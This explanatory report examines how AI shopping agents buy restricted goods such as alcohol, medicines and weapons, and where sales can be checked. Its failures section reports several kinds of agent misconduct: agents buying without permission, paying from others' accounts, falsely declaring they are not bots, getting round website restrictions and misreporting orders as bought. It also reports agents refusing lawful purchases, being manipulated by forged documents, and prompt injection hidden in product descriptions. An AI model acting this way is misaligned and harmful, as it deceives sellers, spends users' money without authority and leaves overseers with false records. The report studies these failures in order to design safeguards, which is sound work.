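# Enforcing restrictions on alcohol, drugs, weapons and financial products when AI agents do the buying

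## How AI agents buy things, and where a sale can be stopped

A purchasing agent is an AI system that selects goods or services and orders them for a user, who may be a person or a business. Some agents stop before paying and show the user the final order. Others complete the purchase within limits the user set earlier, which the payments industry calls "human not present". Agent providers are the companies that build or run these agents, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Perplexity.

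Most of what AI agents buy raises no legal difficulty. The exceptions are restricted goods, which are products and services that the law allows sellers to supply only to some people or only under set conditions. They include alcohol, prescription medicines, firearms and many financial products. The rules for them developed on the assumption that the buyer was a person whom a shop clerk, pharmacist, gun dealer or broker could question and, if necessary, refuse. Online shopping had already weakened that assumption, since a website receives only what the customer types. When an agent makes the purchase, the agent enters that information instead of the customer.

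Suppose a 19-year-old in the United States asks the family's AI assistant to order a bottle of wine. A parent set up the assistant and linked it to the parent's card and online grocery account. The legal age for buying alcohol is 21 in every US state, so the grocer may not sell wine to the 19-year-old, though the parent could buy the same bottle. Whether anyone notices who asked for the wine depends on how the assistant places the order and who handles it along the way.

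### Three ways of buying

The first way is in-assistant checkout, a purchase completed inside the AI product through an interface the seller has opened to it. OpenAI launched the best-known version, Instant Checkout, on 29 September 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users (Fortune, 2025). Stripe, the payments company that developed the underlying message format with OpenAI, described the sequence. The user asked for recommendations and chose a product, and a payment form appeared in the chat. Once the user had picked a payment method, Stripe issued a token, a stand-in for the card that worked only for one seller and one cart total. ChatGPT passed the token to the seller, which could either decline the order or accept it, charge the token and ship the goods. The seller was still the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale.

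Instant Checkout did not last long in that form. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it from November 2025, but shoppers who stayed in the chat completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, as Albu (2026) reported in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Walmart ended the pilot and now places its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where users log in to their Walmart accounts and pay in Walmart's system. TechInformed dates OpenAI's change of course to 24 March 2026, when OpenAI conceded that the first version lacked the flexibility it wanted and turned to product discovery while merchants used their own checkouts. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's change of plan or the retailers' departure came first. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a shopping-agent company, blamed the change of plan for the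 departure, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*. In Albu's account, the poor sales came before Walmart's exit.

Two arrangements took its place, according to *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026). In one, ChatGPT sends the shopper to the merchant's website or mobile app to pay. In the other, the merchant builds an app that runs inside ChatGPT but uses the merchant's own checkout. Josef writes for Checkout.com, which sells checkout services to merchants and so has an interest in the outcome, but one of the reasons given matters a good deal for restricted goods. Each merchant's checkout has its own requirements, including regional compliance, that do not fit easily into a single universal interface. For example, a wine shop can put the age question its lawyers asked for in its own checkout, but a generic "buy" button may have no place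 for it.

Google still offers in-assistant checkout, through a button in the AI Mode of its search engine and in its Gemini assistant, for selected merchants and for products in the United States, Canada and Australia. The customer pays with Google Pay without leaving Google. The seller remains the merchant of record and may be able to adapt the connection to keep its own checkout requirements. TechInformed noted that OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout for approved partners after the March change.

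A browser agent needs no such arrangement with the seller. It operates an ordinary website as a person would, often from the user's logged-in account. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how one works, based on Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its built-in Assistant to find an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon's servers communicate only with the browser on the user's computer.

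Amazon won a court order against the Assistant in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw it out on 4 August. The judges reasoned that US hacking law punishes a person who enters a computer without authorisation, and that the Assistant is a tool, so the user is the one entering Amazon's computers. The court left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case has gone back to the lower court. The decision settles who "accesses" a computer, but the panel did not rule on who "buys" a bottle under a state's liquor law.

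Retailers can still prohibit agents in their terms of service and block them by technical means, and in late 2026 they are split over whether to do so. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Eight days later Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened the checkouts of all its eligible merchants to browser agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents*). Walmart welcomes agents too. About a month after its release, Muse accounted for an average of 72% of daily AI-agent requests in data from the security firm HUMAN (cited in Mousicos, 2026, *Agentic AI*). But 84% of Muse's requests went to product and search pages, so it was mostly browsing rather than buying.

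ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, makes it easier for agents to pay. It gives an agent a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. Only US subscribers on the Pro plan aged 18 or over can use it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. Constantin also lists United Airlines, Amazon and the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan among companies that keep agents out.

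The third way, in which an agent buys stock for a business, is the least developed. Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to procure services, Fortune (2026) reported, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that could "eventually" pay business invoices or let coding agents buy computing power. Reordering whisky for a bar or antibiotics for a clinic would be a small extension of this. The legal check would be different, because the permission to buy usually belongs to the business, in the form of a liquor licence or a pharmacy registration. For whisky, age checks would apply only when the bar sells it to customers.

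### Six points at which somebody can refuse

Whichever way the agent buys, a sale of physical goods passes through the user's request, the product listing, checkout, payment, dispatch and handover. A different party could refuse the sale at each stage, and each party knows different things.

The agent provider is the first party that can stop a sale. Its model receives the request and can decline it or ask a question. The conversation may include details that nobody later in the chain will see, such as a remark that the wine is for a party while the parents are away. However, the provider seldom has proof of who is speaking.

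The next place to stop a sale is the product listing. An assistant with in-assistant checkout can sell only what sellers have put in its catalogue, so a platform can exclude an entire class of goods, as OpenAI's *Get Started* does with age-restricted products. This also prevents adults from buying those goods through the assistant. Excluding goods from the catalogue doesn't stop a browser agent, which reads the grocer's own website, where anyone can see the wine.

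At checkout the seller can ask for a date of birth, a licence number or a prescription, and can refuse the order. As Stripe described Instant Checkout, the merchant kept this power, and it has more of it when checkout happens on its own site. With a browser agent, though, the seller sees an existing customer's account, in this case the parent's.

At payment, banks and card networks generally receive the amount, the merchant and the merchant's line of business, but no list of items. They can therefore tell that a purchase came from a liquor store, but not that a supermarket order included a bottle of liquor. They can refuse a whole type of merchant much more easily than a single product.

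Dispatch deserves more attention than it gets. A seller has hours or days between taking payment and sending the goods, when a pharmacist can read the prescription or a dealer can consult an official record without the buyer being online. The last chance to stop a sale is at handover, when a courier or clerk meets whoever collects the item. Using an agent changes this step least, because an agent can do the earlier steps for its user but cannot take a bottle at the door. Financial products such as shares and cryptocurrencies are not physically delivered, so any check has to happen before the trade goes through.

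### What the restrictions test

The rules themselves ask for quite different facts, and a check that suits one may be useless for another.

| What the rule tests | Example | What somebody has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's age or record | A buyer of alcohol in the United States must be 21 | Who the buyer is, and that person's date of birth |
| Permission from a professional or the state | A US pharmacy may supply the antibiotic amoxicillin only on prescription | That the permission is genuine, current and made out to this patient |
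| Quantity | US federal law caps retail sales of the decongestant pseudoephedrine, an ingredient for making methamphetamine, at 3.6 grams per buyer per day | What the buyer has already bought, including from other shops |
| Place | Some counties in Arkansas ban the retail sale of alcohol | Where the sale happens or where the goods are going |
| Steps the buyer must go through | Since October 2023 UK rules have required crypto firms to show first-time customers a personalised risk warning and make them wait 24 hours | That the buyer, in person, read the warning and had the time to reconsider |

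Place is the easiest of these for software to check, because every order includes a delivery address. A seller working alone cannot enforce a limit on total quantity, because a buyer, or an agent with a list of pharmacies, can purchase a lawful amount at each of ten shops. Only a record that the shops share will reveal the total. Warnings, in the last row, are different because they are meant to change what the buyer thinks. An agent can pass on good evidence of age, prescriptions and addresses, but if it reads a warning and clicks "I understand", it completes the step without the warning reaching the buyer. A warning therefore needs a hand-off, meaning that the agent returns the transaction to the human at that moment.

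Many goods are subject to several kinds of restriction. Someone buying a handgun in the United States may face an age limit, a criminal record check, a state permit and a waiting period, and must meet every requirement that applies.

### Eligibility and authority

Every restriction in the table concerns eligibility, which is whether the law allows this buyer to have this item. Authority is what the user has permitted the agent to do. Legislatures decide who is eligible. The user can give, narrow or withdraw the agent's authority, but this can't make an ineligible buyer eligible. If an agent orders a case of wine that a 50-year-old user never asked for, the purchase is wrong even though the buyer is eligible.

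Payment companies have put most of their effort into controlling and recording what the user has authorized. The limits Axios describes in the Visa system are spending caps, merchant restrictions and rules for when the user must approve. The Instant Checkout token was valid for one seller and one total. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a record of each approval, and some newer systems use mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what the user allowed. These measures help when a user disputes a charge, but they are of very little use in checking whether the person who will drink the wine is 21.

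A face scan, for example, shows that the person who enrolled on the phone approved the order, which is strong evidence that the order was authorized. As evidence of age, it is only as good as the provider's information about that person. An account open to anyone 18 or over would admit the 19-year-old in the example.

That order is awkward because the authority to buy looks sound but the 19-year-old is not eligible. Suppose the parent told the assistant that anyone in the household could order groceries up to $100 a week and never thought about alcohol. The wine costs $15. OpenAI's commerce policy excludes drinks above 0.5% alcohol, so a purchase made inside an assistant on its terms would be stopped at the listing, but an assistant that uses the grocer's website meets no such barrier. The grocer sees a long-standing customer with a date of birth on file, and the bank sees a familiar card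 used at a familiar shop, well under the limit. The parent might reasonably say afterwards that "groceries" never included wine, but that would be a dispute about authority. The legal problem would be the same even if the parent had approved the bottle by name for the 19-year-old.

If the parent had asked for the wine, the grocer and the bank would have received exactly the same data. The two orders differ only in who spoke to the assistant, which the agent provider could notice, and who will take the bottle, which the courier could notice.

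## How delegation to an agent goes wrong

When the 19-year-old asks the family's assistant for wine, the agent provider is the first party that could stop the sale. But the agent has to notice the problem and act on it, and the evidence so far gives several reasons to doubt that it will. Agents have agreed to illegal deals because the law never came up. People have talked them into purchases, and agents have treated a user's tastes as permission to spend the user's money. Some have ticked boxes that only a human can truthfully tick, or have taken orders from whoever was typing. Putting a second agent in charge of the first has not reliably helped.

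A better model would probably fix some of these failures but not others, so they are worth considering separately. Most of the evidence comes from agents that ran small shops or chose ordinary goods such as shoes and televisions, and very little of it directly involves restricted goods.

### The agent does not know the law

One of the clearest cases, involving onions, comes from the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), in which the AI company Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, and later in New York and London as well. Staff asked the agent, called Claudius, for products over Slack, and it found suppliers, set prices and managed the stock. The first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, had lost money. For the second, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that sets up businesses for AI agents to run, moved to Sonnet 4.0 and later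 Sonnet 4.5. They added better tools, including a web browser and a stock list showing what each item had cost, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic gave Claudius no access to any payment interface, so that it had to check with a human before each purchase.

An engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract for a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash looked up wholesale prices and proposed 400 lb at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65. If onions cost $0.80 a pound by then, the shop would pay the engineer $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would pay the shop $60. This is a bet on the future price of onions, and the US Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Neither agent objected, and they were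 ready to go ahead until another staff member told them about the Act. Cash then cancelled the deal and apologised.

The human check before payment might not have caught this. The contract required no payment until January, so the shop could have committed itself without reaching the check. Many financial products also commit the buyer well before any payment is due.

The agents failed to connect an ordinary-sounding request with the Onion Futures Act, although a model of that generation could probably have described the Act if asked. Claudius made a similar mistake when it offered a member of staff $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the shop against thieves. It also had no authority to hire anybody. The same error is easy to make with restricted goods, since the rule may depend on the destination county.

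If the problem is that the rule never comes up, reminding the agent of it helps. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, shops and travel booking, each altered to push the agent into breaking a rule. In the delivery tasks, when the pressure came from the user's own instructions, the agents broke the rule 20.3% of the time on average. Adding the relevant rules to the agents' standing instructions cut this to 4.6%. The reminder helped much less when the pressure came through forged messages from the agents' software tools, where the rate was still 45.3%. The paper gives no separate results for restricted goods, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for a request for wine or antibiotics.

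### Somebody talks the agent into a purchase

Anthropic also gave Claudius to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried to break it. Joanna Stern, whose account To Vima republished, ran the trial for three weeks in late 2025. The "vending machine" was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch-screen. It had no locks or sensors, and customers paid on the honour system. Stern received and shelved the goods.

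Claudius offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes, but the account does not mention any of these arriving. It did order a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, all of which arrived and were given away by Claudius. Wine was the only restricted good known to have reached the newsroom. The account does not mention Claudius asking anyone's age. The recipients were presumably all adults, but anyone who opened the fridge could have taken a bottle. The offers are weaker evidence than the orders because, although they show that Claudius did not treat weapons and tobacco as off limits, a supplier might still have refused the sale.

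The first version of Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another, Rob Barry, made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It approved the console, the fish and the wine at around the same time, and by then it had lost more than $1,000.

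Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have broken down because the conversation had grown too long for the model to keep track of its instructions. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, added that this version of Claude had fewer safeguards than the public one. For the shop in its own offices, Anthropic suspected that the models made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice because it had trained them to be helpful.

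Sellers may also try to mislead a purchasing agent. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reported that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, although Claude Opus never did. Agents also fell for scams in a marketplace that Microsoft simulated in 2025, according to the OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025). In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, text disguised as a system instruction in a product description led some agents to collect sensitive information from their users. An unlicensed pharmacy could use the same trick to tell an agent that a medicine needs no prescription.

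Newer agents seem harder to fool. Ahead of a conference in Arizona at the start of June 2026, Andon Labs gave about 25 Fortune journalists access to an agent that was buying supplies for the event. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead approving a request. That is a clear improvement on the Wall Street Journal trial, but it is limited evidence that the agent was applying the law. Marijuana is legal in Arizona, and the agent also refused edible insects, so it may have been declining anything that had no place at a conference. It also lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and bought everything in a rush the night before.

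A table of each model's refusal rates for requests such as wine for a 19-year-old or antibiotics without a prescription would settle the matter. It would take little work to produce, but nobody appears to have published one. The nearest evidence, from *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), concerns the opposite error, refusing lawful purchases. The paper includes ten requests per model for lawful merchandise on Chinese political or LGBTQ topics, and each of the eight models flatly refused between zero and two of them. Agents can evidently refuse things they have no legal reason to refuse, so a full test would have to count both kinds of mistake.

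### The agent takes a preference for permission

An agent that knows what its user likes can still be wrong to buy it. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tried to measure how often this happens. The researchers, who work at the research arm of the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, built 270 shopping cases from real reviews of clothing and hotels. Each set of cases began with a purchase in which the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information answered the shopper's main concern (such as the fit of a shoe), the price was normal, and the shopper could return the item. The researchers then changed one or two of these conditions at a time.

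Fifteen people acted as shoppers and chose, for each case, whether the agent should skip the purchase, confirm first, or buy automatically. Sixteen models then received the same kind of cases, with instructions that the user had delegated the purchase and did not want to be contacted unless truly necessary. The researchers counted how often a model bought the item when the person had not allowed an automatic purchase. They repeated the test after giving the model a short list of rules drawn from that person's answers, such as "confirm first" when the shopper could not return the item.

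| Model | Bought without permission | Same, with the person's rules written out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |

These results cover six of the sixteen models, including the best and worst in the first column. The rates are high partly because the instructions pushed the models to buy and partly because the people were cautious. Even when everything favoured the purchase, people withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. The fifteen people also disagreed a good deal with one another, and they were acting out profiles, not spending their own money. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a real shopper would object, but they are better evidence that models tend to go further than people want, since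 all sixteen did.

The models followed numeric limits much more reliably than they acted on qualitative reasons not to buy. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, they bought in only 0.4% of cases. When the case described the item as a poor match for the shopper's taste, they bought it 89% of the time. In 60% of the purchases where the product information was inadequate, the model had already recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting. The parent in the wine example limited the assistant to $100 a week for "groceries". If these results carry over, the agent would keep to the limit but interpret "groceries" broadly. This is an extrapolation, because none of the cases involved restricted goods.

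Requiring an agent to ask for approval is an unreliable safeguard, because people often approve actions they didn't request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some reviewed each action themselves, some relied on a model to review it, and some set rules in advance for categories such as spending money. The group that set rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed each action. Most of the rules they chose were "ask me" (114 of 140), and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Similarly, a parent reviewing a long grocery order on a phone may well approve the wine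 along with the milk.

### The agent declares "I am over 21"

Many sellers of alcohol ask the customer to tick a box or enter a date of birth. This declaration informs the seller and makes the buyer answerable if it is false. An agent can pass on the information, but nobody can hold the agent responsible for it. If the agent ticks the box without consulting the user, the seller has a record of a declaration that no person made. The problem is more serious in gun sales, because a dealer's customer may have to declare that the gun is not for someone else.

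Agents sometimes make false declarations. In July 2025 one ticked a box to confirm that it was not a robot, according to PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models, during tests and internal work, had often got round restrictions on real websites when they should have stopped. Neither case involved an age check, but an age check gives an agent a similar reason to make a false declaration, because it has to get past the box to finish its task.

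Websites also give agents a reason to hide that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses an agent that says it is AI. Most of these refusals appear in no published policy and stop once the agent claims to be an ordinary browser. An agent that discloses it is AI will therefore fail at more errands than one that doesn't, and users will tend to prefer the one that completes the purchase. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits users from concealing the role of AI in their dealings with others.

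Developers can train agents to behave better. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, describes a user who asked the agent to fill in a feedback form about a named person. The user had supplied the ratings and permission to submit the form, but not a required comment. The agent asked what to write, entered the answer word for word and submitted the form without asking again. An agent that treated an age question the same way would stop and ask the user.

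That works only if the answer is missing. In the wine example, the grocer already has the parent's date of birth, so the agent finds the field complete and has no reason to stop. Even if it did stop, the 19-year-old could type "yes". The seller would then have a declaration from a real person, but it would be only as reliable as the tick-box on an ordinary website. To make the declaration meaningful, the agent has to hand the transaction back to an identifiable person.

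### Somebody else is giving the instructions

An agent usually assumes that whoever is typing is the user. In the travel-booking tests by Zheng and colleagues, some agents helped pay from other people's accounts because the person typing claimed, falsely and without evidence, to have the right to use them. Some also did so after the researchers had planted records of similar payments in the agents' memory. A household assistant normally keeps this kind of history, so if a teenager's first order on a parent's account goes through, the agent may treat it as a precedent.

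Project Vend had a comic version of the same failure. While staff were voting on a name for the new chief executive agent, one told Claudius that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After some further confusion, it announced that an employee, Mihir, was now the actual chief executive of the business, and the people running the experiment had to intervene.

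Agent providers have begun to estimate their users' ages. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that assigns an age category to an account. But a parent set up the family assistant's account and mostly uses it, so its history will look like an adult's. The prediction could be correct about the account without showing who asked for the wine.

This is even harder when the user isn't present for the purchase. If an agent reorders wine every month under a standing instruction, the most recent evidence about the user may be weeks old, and the person who set up the instruction may have since moved out.

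### A second agent approves the first

Companies that worry about an agent's judgement often add another agent to supervise it. Seymour Cash had that job in Project Vend, with mixed results. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the sale. In the onion case, Cash both approved the contract and wrote its terms. Anthropic pointed out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

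In the second version of the Wall Street Journal's newsroom trial, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 with an agent called Cash in charge, the agents turned down price cuts and special requests for a while. Then Long, one of the reporters, produced a document presenting the business as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide fun, along with forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after some discussion between the two, and everything in the machine was free again.

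A supervisor can add little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose each would miss one illegal order in five. Together they would miss only one in twenty-five if their mistakes were unrelated, but still one in five if their mistakes were the same. Two copies of one model reading the same forged minutes are much closer to the second case.

A separate checker can work well when it has a narrower job. Shimizu and colleagues tested one that judged only whether the product information resolved the shopper's main concern, and they did not show it the instruction to buy. It caught every purchase where the information was inadequate, compared with 60% when the researchers relied on each model's own reading of the evidence. It interrupted only 2% of the purchases where the information was good. The checker was a cheap model in the same class as GPT-5 mini, which as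 a buyer had gone ahead without permission 74% of the time, so the improvement came more from the design of the job than from a more capable model. The test favored the checker, because the researchers had deliberately removed or muddled the information it was checking for. They also ran it on recorded decisions instead of in a live shop.

A separate checker for restricted goods would receive only the basket and the delivery address, and would report whether any item has a legal condition attached. Nobody could talk it into approving an order, because it would have no access to the conversation. It would very probably flag wine, but it could not verify that the person who wanted it was 21.

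### Would better models cure this?

Newer agents will probably avoid most of the failures in these experiments that came from ignorance or gullibility. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, and the agent that the Fortune journalists tested rejected a forged letter, whereas its predecessors had accepted forged board minutes. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Visa test that also supports this. Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance for simulated shoppers who volunteered only some of what they wanted. The agents succeeded about 57% of the time overall, but the best two succeeded 82% of the time. The five most expensive to run averaged 67%, against 50% for the five cheapest.

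Agents that mistake a user's preference for permission to buy are a harder case. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, newer models were not consistently better at this. GPT-5.5 bought without permission as often as GPT-5, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash (61% against 47%). Part of the reason is that people want different things. The researchers could predict where a given person drew the line with a median accuracy of 79%, but only after seeing 30 to 40 of that person's decisions. Knowing someone's attitude to buying clothes was little help in predicting their attitude to booking hotels. Even a very capable model would need to be told what a person allows, or to ask.

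Greater capability doesn't let a model identify who is typing, because the model has only the words and data it receives. If a 19-year-old writes "add a bottle of red wine" in a parent's account, at a time when the parent often shops, the model receives exactly what it would have received from the parent, so it has no basis for treating the two requests differently.

A request usually contains some clue to the buyer's age, such as an unfamiliar turn of phrase or a remark about a party. A better model would make more use of these clues, but it would still be guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that one wine request in twenty comes from someone under 21, and that the model flags four out of five of these and wrongly flags one adult in ten. Out of 1,000 requests, 50 come from people under 21, and the model flags 40 of them and misses ten. It also flags 95 adults, so most of the people it flags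 are entitled to buy the wine. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask for proof of age, but not to refuse the sale, and the absence of a flag doesn't prove that the buyer is old enough.

Proof of age has to come from outside the conversation with the agent. The drinks-trade publication The Buyer points out that an online alcohol seller with a valid mandate must still connect the order to that customer's age check. An agent can help by recognising that an alcohol order needs an age check and stopping until it has one. If it continues without one, parties later in the chain may have no sign that the check is missing.

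## Keeping restricted goods out of AI checkout

OpenAI and Google exclude whole categories of goods from purchases inside their own AI products, so nobody has to work out who is buying. An assistant can refuse to sell wine to everyone, for example, even if it cannot tell a 19-year-old from the parent who owns the account.

### What OpenAI and Google exclude

OpenAI's commerce policies, last updated on 29 September 2026, determine which products and merchants can appear in ChatGPT's shopping features, so a banned product should not appear at all, even as a listing that links to the seller's own site. Google's limit is narrower. Its guide for sellers, *Prepare your Merchant Center account*, lists the products ineligible for checkout. A bottle of wine that meets Google's ordinary listing rules may still appear in a search, but without the button to buy it there.

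| Kind of good | OpenAI: banned from shopping features | Google: ineligible for checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Drinks above 0.5% alcohol, and distilling kits | Anything that requires an ID check, including alcohol |
| Nicotine | Tobacco, vapes, nicotine pouches and smoking accessories | Anything that requires an ID check, including tobacco |
| Medicines | Prescription-only medicines, regulated drugs and supplements | Healthcare products and pharmaceuticals |
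| Weapons | Firearms, ammunition, explosives, pepper spray and stun guns, plus items such as "certain knives" where the law restricts them | Weapons |
| Financial services | Crypto, debt relief, credit repair and unregulated services such as cheque cashing | Subscriptions and purchases by instalment |

The bans on financial services have little to do with protecting buyers. OpenAI says its list covers things that payment networks and financial partners commonly restrict. The list includes timeshares and cruise tickets, for which customers often dispute the charge, but doesn't include shares or insurance from a licensed firm. Google's financial entries are ways of paying, not regulated products. Google also excludes engraved gifts, used goods and pre-orders, so alcohol is one of many things that a standard "buy" button handles badly.

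OpenAI's list has grown quickly. The 14 April 2026 version had a heading for supplements but no ban on them, and it did not mention smoking accessories or hazardous chemicals. All three were on the list by September. A platform can add to its list with almost no effort, but each addition also affects people who may lawfully buy the product, including products like multivitamins, which any adult can buy in an American supermarket.

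### How the ban works

Sellers list their goods in an assistant by sending the platform a product feed, a file with one row for each item. OpenAI's *Feed Reference* requires nine fields, such as title, description, price and stock status, but the product category is optional. Items can appear in search unless the seller turns it off, but checkout is off by default, and turning it on also requires a separate arrangement with OpenAI.

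The product feed that merchants send to OpenAI has no working field for a legal age limit. OpenAI warns that age-restriction fields "do not establish purchase restrictions", and the "age group" field describes whom a product is for, such as toddlers. Labeling a bottle of wine "21+" therefore doesn't restrict its sale, so the merchant has to leave it out of the feed. OpenAI makes merchants responsible for excluding such products. It accepts feeds only from approved partners, and it can remove a product or ban a seller that breaks the rules.

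Google relies on a flag called `checkout_eligibility`. If the seller sets it to FALSE or leaves it out, the product cannot go through Google's checkout. PPC Land's *Google's UCP checkout help page is finally here* reports that only listings with the flag's parent attribute show the checkout button. The default is sensible because it keeps a small shop's wine out of checkout if the shop forgets to set the flag, but a supermarket that turns on checkout for its whole catalogue has to exclude each alcoholic product itself.

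A separate Google flag governs cart transfer, which moves the shopper's basket to the seller. It has the opposite default, so once a seller has set up the feature, every product approved for Google's free listings is eligible unless the seller opts it out. One of Google's examples is a product closed to checkout but open to cart transfer. That would be a reasonable setting for wine, provided the seller's own checkout asks for proof of age.

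Sellers do not always decide item by item which products AI assistants can list. Digiday reported that Shopify's Agentic Storefronts automatically makes eligible products available to AI platforms. This saves a small shop work, but the owner may never have considered whether an assistant should list a particular product.

Platforms can check the product listings sellers send, and large marketplaces increasingly use AI models to do this. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026) describes how one was trained for the Chinese app WeChat. Each training example combines a listing's title, photographs and product details with the platform's rules and a decision on whether the listing complies. The model learns to identify restricted goods and to detect pictures that don't match the title or category, such as a bottle of wine in a listing for grape juice.

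Any such filter will miss some restricted goods and block some permitted ones, and the platform has to choose which mistake to reduce. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,000 accounts from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, 596 of them risky. When at least 95% of flagged accounts had to be risky, their best model caught 71.3% of the risky accounts, missing about 171 and wrongly flagging about 22. At 90%, it missed about 91 and wrongly flagged about 56. A filter for product listings may do better, since a bottle of gin is probably easier to recognise than a dishonest account, but the platform would face the same choice.

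### The payment networks' own restrictions

Card networks apply restrictions by type of business, regardless of what the feed contains. Visa assigns each merchant a category code, and in July 2024 it introduced one for gun and ammunition shops. Under Visa's Integrity Risk Program, a bank that processes payments for merchants must register before it takes on merchants in high-risk categories, and it needs separate approval for each top-tier category.

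Payment processors add their own conditions. Merchant Service Depot's *MSD High Risk UW Guidelines* (2025) require online tobacco sellers to register with Visa and Mastercard and to show a 21+ age check in a pop-up and at the foot of the website. Moneris' *Prohibited Merchant Segments and Transactions* bans some financial businesses, including platforms for binary options and contracts for difference, both ways of betting on price movements.

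In *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, Brannon (2026) calls pop-ups "just decorative" when an AI skips the normal page. Brannon, whose firm advises online sellers, recommends putting the control on the seller's server, which every order has to pass through.

A block on the card would be harder for an agent to avoid. Veem's *Blocked merchant category codes for virtual cards* lists the types of merchant where the payments company's cards cannot be used, including gambling businesses and sellers of explosives and small arms. If the issuer of an agent's card did the same, the agent could not pay a gun shop even if it found the shop by browsing. Visa's main rulebook has expressly covered purchases by agents since at least April 2026, but the provisions that FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes concern identity checks and payment tokens, not the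 goods being bought.

Category codes cannot identify a single bottle of alcohol in a supermarket order. A dishonest merchant may also be using the wrong code, which is why Visa's risk guide for marketplaces covers miscoded gambling and "transaction laundering", in which one business runs its card payments through another's account.

### How often banned goods get through

In OpenAI's first version of checkout, retailers ended up offering exclusive products that they had never meant to sell there, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*. Retailers can list alcohol by accident in the same way.

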